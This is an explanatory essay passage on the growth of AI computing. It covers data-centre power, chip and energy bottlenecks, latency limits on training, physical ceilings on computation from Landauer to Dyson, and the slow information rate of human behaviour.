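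Individual sites have reached the gigawatt scale. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Amazon built it for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas has 824. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

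A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the most power of any site in Epoch AI's list of *AI data centers*, but only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which ranks first in computation. Since 2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year), according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computation has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year). The ratio of record computation to record power has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, which matches the 40 per cent annual gain in chip efficiency.

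### Brains and data centres

Data centres' consumption of 485 TWh a year is an average of about 55 GW, about a third of the roughly 160 GW that all human brains draw. The IEA's projection of 950 TWh for 2030 is an average of 108 GW. If consumption kept growing at the same rate after that, about 14 per cent a year, data centres would draw more power than brains from around 2033. New Carlisle's computing hardware alone can draw as much power as about 52 million brains.

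The two totals don't cover the same things, because the data-centre figure includes cooling, photo storage and film streaming, while the figure for brains leaves out the bodies that keep them alive. A whole person uses about 100 watts, so humanity uses about 800 GW, some 15 times as much as data centres.

Power use is also a poor measure of how much thinking is done. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of those were running. At top speed, the running chips could perform 1.6 × 10²² FLOP per second, or 0.2 per cent of Carlsmith's middle estimate for all human brains. Across his full range of estimates, the share runs from 20 per cent down to 0.002 per cent. Yet machines used a third as much power as the brains.

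Most of the difference comes from efficiency. At top speed, an H100 performs about as many operations per second as one brain, by Carlsmith's middle estimate, but with its share of the server and cooling it draws about 1,700 watts, as much as 85 brains. If chips' efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year from the H100's 2022 level, they would match the brain's around 2035. That date moves by about 14 years if Carlsmith's middle estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, as it could be.

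Machines that drew ten times as much power as all human brains would need about half of today's electricity supply. That would be an enormous amount to build, but it wouldn't require new physics.

### Waiting for turbines, transformers and chips

Electricity limits how fast computing can grow long before it limits the total. A developer can often build a data centre faster than a utility can connect it. Epoch AI finds that large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. The IEA reported in 2025 that a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years and that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

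Buyers still wait two to three years for transformers, about five years for gas turbines, and one to two years for high-end memory, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the International Energy Agency's 2026 report by a reviewer of the previous report. Gas turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025.

Some developers respond by generating their own power. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of gas plants at data-centre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States, although only about a fifth of the planned projects had started clearing land or building. An AI site's demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, so a private plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the site uses. These developers must also wait for turbines alongside other buyers.

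Nikita Ostrovsky of Epoch AI is less concerned about power. In *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), he argues that energy costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips will find a way to pay for power. As evidence that they can move fast, he cites xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW site into operation in 122 days. He also mentions an estimate that the US grid could spare 76 GW if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, making the cuts when demand from other users peaks. He concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

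Spending more money can't shorten every delay. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip, to last until at least the end of 2027. Analysts at the market-research firm IDC told Smith and colleagues that the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, currently limits the market. They therefore expect total die production to stay close to their current estimates even if each future chip contains more silicon.

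Some companies want to avoid the grid by computing in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. It calculated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram, which might happen by the mid-2030s, for the cost of launching and running such a system to come close to a ground data centre's energy costs. In January 2026, SpaceX applied to American regulators to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Heat is harder to remove in a vacuum. A flat panel at 27°C radiates about 920 watts per square metre from its two faces, so a one-gigawatt orbital data centre would need over a square kilometre of panel. It would also need as many chips as a data centre of the same power on the ground.

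### Cheaper tasks and higher consumption

The price of a fixed task is falling much faster than chips are improving. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Part of the drop came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove those effects, they looked only at open models, which many firms can run and sell, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. That left a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms.

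Energy per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. The known improvements, a 40 per cent gain in operations per joule and a threefold cut in operations per task, together account for a fall of only about 4.2-fold. Better use of each chip and shorter number formats could explain some of the rest. The IEA and Gundlach's team also studied different tasks, which may account for part of the gap.

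Total consumption has risen anyway. Video generation, long reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text queries, which use too little to explain the rise. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. Suppose 100 people each send one short query, and improvements in energy per operation and operations per query then cut the energy used per query by 90%. If ten of those people switch to agents that use 1,000 times as much energy as one of the more efficient queries, total consumption rises to about ten times its original level.

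The IEA reports that the major providers also tripled their active users and increased revenue fivefold in a year. Ostrovsky adds that developers spend their savings from efficiency on larger models, which attract more customers. Efficiency did hold consumption down in the 2010s, because firms moved their work from poorly run server rooms to large, well-run data centres. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that AI companies start out in such buildings, so they can't make that saving.

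Efficiency gains have so far sped up the growth of total activity. Whether they also increase usable output depends on how valuable the extra tasks are.

### Moving data inside one machine

A chip can multiply numbers far faster than it can fetch them. To write one token, an ordinary language model uses all of its weights, the stored numbers that make it up. A model with 35 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 70 gigabytes. By Nvidia's specification, an H100 chip reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second from memory, so fetching the weights takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds. A chip that serves one user therefore writes about 48 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

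Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that each time the chip reads a weight from memory, it uses it for hundreds of conversations. This raises the total number of tokens produced but doesn't make any single conversation faster. The number of conversations is limited because the chip must store data for each one in the same memory, and that data grows as the conversation gets longer. An agent that has been working for hours therefore leaves less room for other conversations.

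A rough check suggests that these losses are real. With the factors from the chain, a chatbot reply of 10¹⁴ FLOP should take about 0.12 watt-hours. Ostrovsky puts a reply to a 100-word prompt at 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy spent developing the model. According to Epoch AI, AI power is split about equally among training, experiments and running models, which suggests about 0.2 watt-hours for the reply itself. That would mean chips run at about a quarter of their top speed, below the 40 per cent Meta achieved in training.

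To make one conversation faster, an operator can divide the model among several chips that read their parts at the same time. The chips then have to exchange partial results at every layer. If the model has 60 layers with two exchanges each, and each exchange takes ten microseconds, the delays add up to 1.2 milliseconds per token. Even with unlimited chips, the model then can't write more than about 830 tokens a second. This is one reason manufacturers now pack 72 chips into a single rack, where the connections are short.

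### The delay that caps a training run

Training has a similar problem on a larger scale. A developer feeds the model a batch of text, calculates how each weight should change and updates the weights. The next batch needs the updated weights, so if the chips are at different sites, the sites must exchange their updates first. For a model with ten trillion weights at two bytes each, each exchange is 160 terabits. Sending that would take 0.04 seconds at 4 petabits a second, the low end of what Epoch AI expected of links between data centres, or 27 minutes over an ordinary 100-gigabit line.

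Developers can cope with distance if they buy enough fibre. Epoch AI has since sketched a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The delay in each step is more stubborn. Its 2024 study called the resulting limit the latency wall, and a standard rule of thumb, six operations per weight for each token of training text, shows how it arises:

largest run = (duration ÷ shortest possible step) × tokens per step × 6 × weights

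If a run lasts nine months, or 2.4 × 10⁷ seconds, and each step takes at least 0.05 seconds, there is time for at most about 480 million steps. With ten million tokens per step and 10¹⁴ weights, the largest possible run is about 2.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP for chips of the H100's generation.

More chips allow bigger batches, but beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, extra text in a step improves the model less and less, so the developer pays for computation that adds little. Faster links or a different layout would raise the limit on how fast a single run can go. A company with spare chips could also start a second run, although two separate models aren't the same as one larger model.

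### The 2024 forecast two years later

Epoch AI's study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power likely to run short first and chips second. It estimated the power needed by scaling up from Llama 3.1, which needed 27 MW for training. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but more efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, shorter number formats by a factor of two, and longer runs by a factor of three. The run would therefore need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or about 6 GW. In a later paper written with the American research organisation EPRI, Epoch AI gave a range of 4 to 16 GW.

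| | 2024 expectation for 2030 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single campus | 1 to 5 GW | About 1 GW in November 2026, with 2.3 GW planned for 2028 |
| US data-centre electricity | 400 TWh, a Goldman Sachs projection | 649 TWh forecast for 2030 by Smith and colleagues |
| AI chips, in H100-equivalents | 20 to 400 million for training alone | About 20 million sold for all uses by the end of 2025 |
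| Largest training run | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Around 10²⁶ FLOP |

Construction has kept pace with the forecast, and projections of American electricity use now exceed it. The number of chips tripled in 2025, and even if it only doubles each year from now on, it will pass 100 million before 2030. The study identified high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, as the constraints on chip production, and memory is still scarce.

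Training runs would have to grow five- to sevenfold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, somewhat faster than the usual four- to fivefold. This assumes a starting point of 10²⁶, Ostrovsky's round figure for recent frontier models, as companies publish little about their largest runs. Companies also use most of their research computation for experiments and abandoned models, so a final run accounts for only a small part of the total.

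These figures are relevant to the composition argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that the computation available for running models grows 2.5-fold a year, and growth in 2025 exceeded that rate. But if electricity for AI triples by 2030, as the IEA projects, and chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year, machines will perform about 16 times as many operations in 2030 as in 2025, which is growth of about 1.7-fold a year. At 2.5-fold a year, the increase over those five years would be almost 100-fold.

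Growth at the fastest rates would also become unaffordable. The largest developers have recently quadrupled their computing power each year, partly by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that five of them together used less than half of the total at the end of 2025. Once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as production. With chips getting about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, the industry would then have to more than double its investment annually to keep quadrupling its computing power. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion of investment in 2027, almost 1 per cent of world output. Doubling every year would bring that to $8 trillion in 2030 and $64 trillion in 2033, more than half of everything the world now produces.

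## Physical ceilings on computation

The laws of physics limit how much computation a joule of energy can power, how fast a piece of matter can change state and how much information it can hold. A shortage of money would stop the growth of human and machine cognition long before these limits did, but investors can sometimes find more money. Any claim that cognition can grow without limit eventually has to account for the physical limits, because nobody can change them.

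### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. The argument has four steps.

1. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit could be in either of two states. Resetting the cell to zero leaves only one.
2. Entropy equals k ln W, where W is the number of possible states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Going from two states to one therefore lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2.
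3. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Releasing heat E into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by E/T.

The heat released must therefore be at least

E = kT ln 2

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that limit, one joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple a metre, could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

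The energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculates that an erasure at 3 kelvin, about the temperature of empty space, takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at room temperature. Only a computer with cold surroundings can make this saving. On Earth, even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300, which brings the total energy back to the room-temperature figure.

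### From erasures to operations

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, converts the Landauer limit into operations per joule. It assumes that each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, which erases 8 bits. Intermediate steps erase a few more, and the note rounds the total to 10. It also rounds the number of erasures per joule down to 3 × 10²⁰, so the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips achieve about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve about three-million-fold. If it keeps rising by 40 per cent a year, chips will reach the limit in about 44 years.

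The starting point depends on how one measures the efficiency of today's chips. Sharma uses 10¹² FLOP per joule because real workloads run well below manufacturers' peak speeds. This lower figure widens the gap to about 7.5 orders of magnitude.

Assuming ten bit erasures per operation also looks optimistic for ordinary circuits. A textbook circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains several hundred logic gates. If each gate discards one bit, the ceiling drops to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, only five orders of magnitude above Forethought's figure for today's efficiency.

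Thermal noise becomes a problem even sooner. A switch needs an energy barrier between its two positions, and the chance that thermal noise pushes it over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, that chance is one in two. A chip with 10¹¹ transistors that each switch 10⁹ times a second has 10²⁰ chances for error every second. Limiting it to about one error a second requires a barrier of 46 kT, about 66 times the Landauer limit, and ordinary chips turn that energy into heat every time they switch. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk projected that thermal noise would start to limit silicon transistors by about 2030, although other materials might allow smaller transistors.

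*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gives a far larger estimate of the room for improvement. It puts the energy used to generate one token at about 1.8 joules and the Landauer minimum at 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, a gap of more than 19 orders of magnitude. That minimum covers only the 12 or so bits in the finished token. But a model performs around 10¹² operations to produce the token, and if each erases 10 bits, the minimum rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules. The gap is then just under eight orders of magnitude, close to the other estimates. Reaching the paper's lower minimum would require a program that could choose the same token with almost no irreversible steps.

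In one scenario in Sharma's preprint, the Landauer limit would matter within a decade. Sharma assumes that the computation used in the largest training runs grows tenfold a year from 2026 to 2035, or a billionfold in all. If the energy for these runs grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000, efficiency would have to improve by a factor of one million to ten million, reaching 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Sharma treats this scenario as a stress test. The other two, with growth of about 3.5-fold and 4.2-fold a year, stay far below the limit.

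### Computing without erasing

Landauer's argument applies only to steps that lose information. A computer that replaces the pair (3, 5) with (3, 8) has done an addition, and it can recover the 5 by subtracting. No information is lost, so there is no minimum release of heat. An ordinary AND gate does lose information, because it outputs zero for three different pairs of inputs and the zero doesn't show which pair it was.

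Reversible computing uses only steps whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. A program can keep a record of everything it does, copy the answer into blank memory and then run backwards to clear the record. The simplest version of this method roughly doubles the number of steps and needs enough memory to hold the whole record. Better methods need much less memory. Sandberg cites a proof by the IBM physicist Charles Bennett that any program has a reversible version that needs only slightly more time and memory.

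The larger drawback is that a real circuit approaches zero heat only as it runs more and more slowly. In simple models, the heat released per step falls in proportion to the speed, so cutting energy use a thousandfold means running each chip a thousand times slower and buying a thousand times as many chips to maintain the same total output. An operator might accept this if electricity were scarce, but not if chips were.

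Some erasure is also unavoidable. Sandberg points out that error correction loses information because it turns many possible wrong states into one right state. High energy barriers make errors rare, so correcting them takes little energy. A machine that takes in unpredictable information from outside can't run the world backwards to clear its memory. It must store everything it has ever taken in or use energy to erase some of it.

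Reversible computing doesn't yet contribute to the growth of AI. In 2025 Forethought still wrote "if reversible computing is possible", and Sharma's 2026 comparison of efficiency includes only conventional machines.

### How fast matter can compute

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits speed instead of heat. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible state can perform at most

operations per second = 2E/πħ

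where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The system needs to contain this energy but doesn't have to use it up.

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applies the theorem to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. If all its mass is available as energy, E = mc² gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. An H100 chip, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, is more than 30 orders of magnitude below that limit, even if each FLOP takes thousands of elementary operations.

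The Bekenstein bound limits storage. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

bits = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light. For the one-litre laptop, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd reaches a much lower figure, about 10³¹ bits, by working out how many states the laptop's energy could really occupy in that volume. The Bekenstein bound is so loose that other limits matter first.

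Neither figure is a realistic engineering target. A laptop that turned all its mass into usable energy would be at about a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares it to "a small piece of the Big Bang". If its surface radiated freely, it would give off as much power as the Sun, to within a factor of ten, and lose all its energy in less than a billionth of a second.

Sandberg estimates that computers made of ordinary matter can switch at most around 10¹⁵ times per second, because faster switching takes more energy than chemical bonds can withstand. That is several hundred thousand times faster than today's chips, but a dense machine would overheat before reaching that speed. A molecular computer with 10¹² bits in each cubic centimetre, erasing each bit 10¹⁵ times a second, would release at least 2.8 million watts of heat per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

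### Heat and distance in very large machines

If individual processors can't get much faster, a civilisation can still build more of them. Sandberg's paper examines planet-sized computers, which science-fiction readers and futurists call Jupiter brains. Such machines are hard to cool, because doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its volume by eight but its surface area by only four.

A ball that releases P watts per cubic metre and radiates from its surface at temperature T can have a radius of at most

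r = 3σT⁴ / P

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. A human brain releases about 15,000 watts per cubic metre. A solid ball of equally dense machinery could be only 11 metres in radius before its surface passed 1,000 kelvin, roughly the point at which molecular machines fail. It would have the volume of about four million brains. Designers could go further by pumping coolant to separate radiators or by spreading the machine out, but spreading it out makes signals travel further.

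Sandberg's worked example is Zeus, a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km and about 1.8 times the Earth's mass. A solid diamond ball much larger than that would collapse under its own weight. Light covers 300,000 km a second, so the delay from the centre to the surface is

9,000 km ÷ 300,000 km per second = 0.03 seconds

The parts of Zeus switch once every picosecond, a trillionth of a second, so each part could take 30 billion steps while waiting for a message. A human nerve cell takes about a millisecond per step. If Zeus took as many steps per unit of experienced time as a human brain does, the wait would feel like almost a year.

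Connections fill nearly all of Zeus, taking up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface. Zeus runs at 4 kelvin so that each erasure takes less energy, but at that temperature it can radiate only about 10 gigawatts, less than a fifth of what the world's data centres draw today. That is enough power for 2.6 × 10³² erasures a second. At 10 erasures per FLOP, Zeus could do about three million times as much ordinary computation as Carlsmith's middle estimate for all human brains. It would have to compute reversibly to do more.

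A swarm of computers around the Sun at the Earth's distance would have far more energy, but an average message would take 11 minutes, or about 21,000 years of experienced time on the same scale. Sandberg also calculates that a solar shell cooled only by radiation would erase the most bits if its radius were 629 light-hours. A message from the centre would take 26 days to reach it.

These delays limit how quickly the parts can work as one thinker, not the total number of operations. Sandberg estimates that a mind as quick and unified as a person's could extend across about 30,000 km before delays slowed it down. In anything bigger, fast local parts would have to do most of the processing while a slower whole coordinated them, as already happens in the human brain.

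### Thirty-two orders of magnitude

Forethought adds up how far AI's effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits, leaving aside human constraints such as regulation.

| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | Comparison with human learning, plus improvements on the brain |
| Chip efficiency | About 6 | The Landauer limit |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | About 5 | A 100-fold larger share of electricity and 3,000 times more energy |
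| Chip production with the Sun's whole output | About 9 more | A billion times more energy again |
| Total | About 32 | |

The production figures are the most secure, because astronomers know how much energy the Sun gives off, but reaching them would still involve drastic changes. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so 3,000 times as much is 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Collecting that much sunlight would leave only the rest for farms and forests. Fusion plants could supply the same power without taking up land, but their heat would add to the sunlight the Earth already absorbs and warm the planet by about 27°C.

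Sharma's preprint estimates the hardware part of the total in operations per second for civilisations classed by the power they command, a ranking the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A planetary civilisation with 10¹⁶ watts that used 1 per cent of it for computing would have 10²⁶ FLOP per second at Sharma's figure for present-day efficiency, or about one brain-equivalent for each of ten billion people. A civilisation that used the Sun's entire output for computing would have 3.8 × 10³⁸ at the same efficiency. Raising efficiency to Forethought's limit would bring this to about 10⁴⁶, more than 10²¹ times Carlsmith's middle estimate for all living people.

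### Doubts about the software figure

Software accounts for 12 of the 32 orders of magnitude, and no law of physics fixes that number. Forethought starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumed that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. To this Forethought adds four to ten orders of magnitude, Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how far better data and algorithms could improve on the brain. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

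Each of these inputs could be wrong by a lot. The 10²⁴ matches about 30 years of brain computation at Carlsmith's middle estimate, and his range extends a factor of 100 in both directions, which alone puts the first gap anywhere from three to seven orders of magnitude. Recent frontier models took around 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and if one of them were as capable as a person, the gap from the middle estimate would be two orders of magnitude instead of five. The comparison also ignores evolution, which gave the brain much of its structure before any learning began.

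A gain in training doesn't automatically carry over to other work. For some tasks, mathematicians have proved that large savings are impossible. Sorting a million names by comparing them in pairs, for example, takes at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case. Other tasks may allow large savings, but nobody has shown that the average saving across tasks is anywhere near 12 orders of magnitude. Forethought says that its software and chip limits might be higher, but the software limit might equally be lower.

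### Time to the ceiling

The time it takes to use up a given amount of room depends mostly on the growth rate:

years = orders of magnitude ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

Growth of 25-fold a year, the rate in the composition argument, would use up 32 orders of magnitude in about 23 years (32 ÷ log₁₀ 25). Growth of 4 per cent a year, the rate for human research effort, would take about 1,900 years.

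| Room counted | Orders of magnitude | At 25-fold a year | At 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with the Sun's whole output | 32 | 23 years | 1,900 years |
| The same, with software at 7 instead of 12 | 27 | 19 years | 1,600 years |
| Everything, with energy captured on Earth | 23 | 16 years | 1,350 years |
| Hardware only, with the Sun's whole output | 20 | 14 years | 1,200 years |

At the faster rate, a large error in the estimated ceiling makes little difference to when growth reaches it. If reversible computing raised the ceiling by ten orders of magnitude, growth would reach it only seven years later.

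But 23 years is a misleading forecast even if all the limits are right. If software supplied the tenfold part of the 25-fold rate, it would reach its limit after 12 years. Hardware, which supplies the other 2.5-fold, would then need another 38 years to reach its own limit, so the full ceiling would be about 50 years away. Building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun by then would also require a huge amount of construction, which more thinking alone might not speed up.

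Leaving the solar system wouldn't allow growth of 25-fold a year to continue for long. There are perhaps 15,000 stars within 100 light-years, so travelling at the speed of light for a century would multiply the available energy by about 15,000. Growth at that rate would use up the increase in three years. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates that the whole universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since it began. If the physical computation done by today's AI chips grew 25-fold a year, it would pass 10¹²⁰ operations a year in about 65 years.

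Physical computation therefore cannot grow exponentially forever, and at the rates now being discussed, that growth would have to end soon. A civilisation could still think forever if it were willing to slow down.

### Endless thought from a finite store of energy

In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out how life might survive forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He assumed that consciousness depends on how matter is arranged, and that the same arrangement could exist in other materials at much lower temperatures. He also assumed that a creature at half the temperature would live at half the speed without noticing any difference.

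On these assumptions, a creature at temperature T uses power in proportion to T². Halving the temperature halves the speed of thought and cuts the power to a quarter, so each thought takes half as much energy. Dyson estimated that a moment of human consciousness, lasting about a second, uses up about 10²³ bits.

Slowing down isn't enough by itself, because the creature's waste heat falls with the square of its temperature, while the most heat that cold matter can radiate falls with the cube. Halving the temperature leaves a quarter of the heat to remove but only an eighth of the capacity to remove it. Below some temperature, the creature would overheat, and if it stayed at that minimum, it would eventually use up its energy.

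Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature thinks for a while, then sleeps while its radiator gets rid of the heat. Suppose its temperature falls in proportion to t^(−p), where t is time, and the share of time it spends awake falls at the same rate. The speed of thought, averaged over waking and sleeping, then falls as t^(−2p) and the power as t^(−3p). Adding these up over all future time gives an infinite amount of thought if p is at most 1/2, and a finite energy bill if p is more than 1/3. Any value between them satisfies both conditions. With p = 0.4 and a clock that starts at 1, the creature's progress looks like this:

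| Time on the clock | Thought so far, in units of one clock period at the starting speed | Share of energy used |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 15 | 75% |
| 10 billion | 495 | 99% |

The energy never quite runs out, and the amount of thought has no upper limit.

### The reply from Krauss and Starkman

*Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) argues that computation can't continue forever by running at ever lower temperatures. Astronomers had just found evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, as it would if empty space contained a constant density of energy. In such a universe, faint radiation at a fixed temperature fills all of space, and nothing can get colder than that without a refrigerator.

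Their figures give a minimum temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. At that temperature, a joule could erase around 5 × 10⁵² bits, about 10³² times as many as at room temperature. Waiting for the universe to cool would therefore raise the limit on computation enormously but not remove it. The two physicists also say that no one could extract useful work from the energy of empty space if its density stays constant. This counts against the distant civilisation in Deutsch's book, which would run on the energy that drives the expansion.

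They make several further arguments that don't depend on the universe's expansion accelerating. In any universe that expands forever, a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter and energy, because these thin out faster than its machines can reach them. Hibernation requires an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually fail while everyone is asleep. Reversible computing doesn't help, because a finite memory fills up and the civilisation must then erase something or go over the same data again, and endless repetition would add to total cognitive activity without contributing anything new.

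Krauss and Starkman describe very distant limits. They calculate that the available energy could support creatures with a metabolism like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that both sides could be right. A digital machine stores information in separate energy levels. Once its surroundings are much colder than the gap between those levels, it can't change state. Dyson conceded that digital life would then die, but he argued that analog life might survive. His example is the living cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*, whose dust grains signal to each other through electric and magnetic forces. As the cloud cools, it expands, and the number of states available to each grain rises with the 3/2 power of the cloud's size. The cloud would have no fixed energy gap, and its memory could keep growing. Dyson added that his opponents had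 not yet conceded.

His reply addresses the energy gap but not the minimum temperature, which would stop a cloud from cooling just as it would stop a chip. The dispute is therefore about whether the acceleration lasts. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) concludes that this depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, whose strength may change over time. Most of the models it considers do not allow life to continue forever. If dark energy faded, temperatures could keep falling and the cloud could go on thinking, sleeping longer and longer between periods of thought.

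## How fast people can direct and read machines

Part of today's combined human and machine cognition is slow because people have to tell machines what they want and read what comes back. Building more chips doesn't make people type or read faster.

### Measuring a typist in bits per second

Throughput is the number of bits per second that a person turns into distinct choices or messages. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers, and ten bits are enough to pick one option out of about a thousand. Psychologists began to measure people's throughput in the 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes an early experiment in which Hick varied the number of options in a simple choice task and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of that number. Each doubling of the options added the same delay, so people gained information at a constant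 rate however many options they had.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, start with a typist copying a handwritten page. A fast one manages 120 words a minute, or two a second:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character of English text carries about one bit of information on average. A free choice among 32 keys would carry five bits, but English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess the next letter, and an expected letter carries little information. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

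Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, puts a number on this:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible action. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47. The information in a second of behaviour is then

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty about what a person will do in that second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. It covers errors and other variation unrelated to the task, and it is zero for a typist who makes no mistakes.

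Most people type more slowly than this typist. Researchers in Finland analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers and found an average speed of 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024), which is about 4 bits per second.

### Ten bits out of a billion

Zheng and Meister gathered similar figures from laboratory experiments, memory contests and computer games.

| Task | Bits per second |
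|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | 5 |
| Placing pieces in Tetris, top players | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Playing StarCraft at the height of a battle | up to 17 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
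| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking | 39 |

Each figure depends on counting the possible outcomes. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so a champion who inspects one for 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded has taken in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. A pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second.

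The results span a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is a round number for the middle of a broad range. Zheng and Meister are more interested in how far this rate falls below sensory input. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has six million cones, so the cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. If sensory input is about 10⁹ bits per second, behaviour uses one bit in 100 million, and nobody can explain why the ratio is so large.

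The exact ratio depends on where one measures the input. Circuits in the retina compress the image before it leaves the eye, and Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at no more than 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites recordings from guinea pigs that suggest about 10 million for a human eye, which would still mean that a person acts on only one bit in a million.

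### Bits that the estimate leaves out

Paradromics, which develops brain implants, counts the body's movements differently. If each of 14 groups of joints can take ten positions, and someone records every group's position ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, well above anything in the table.

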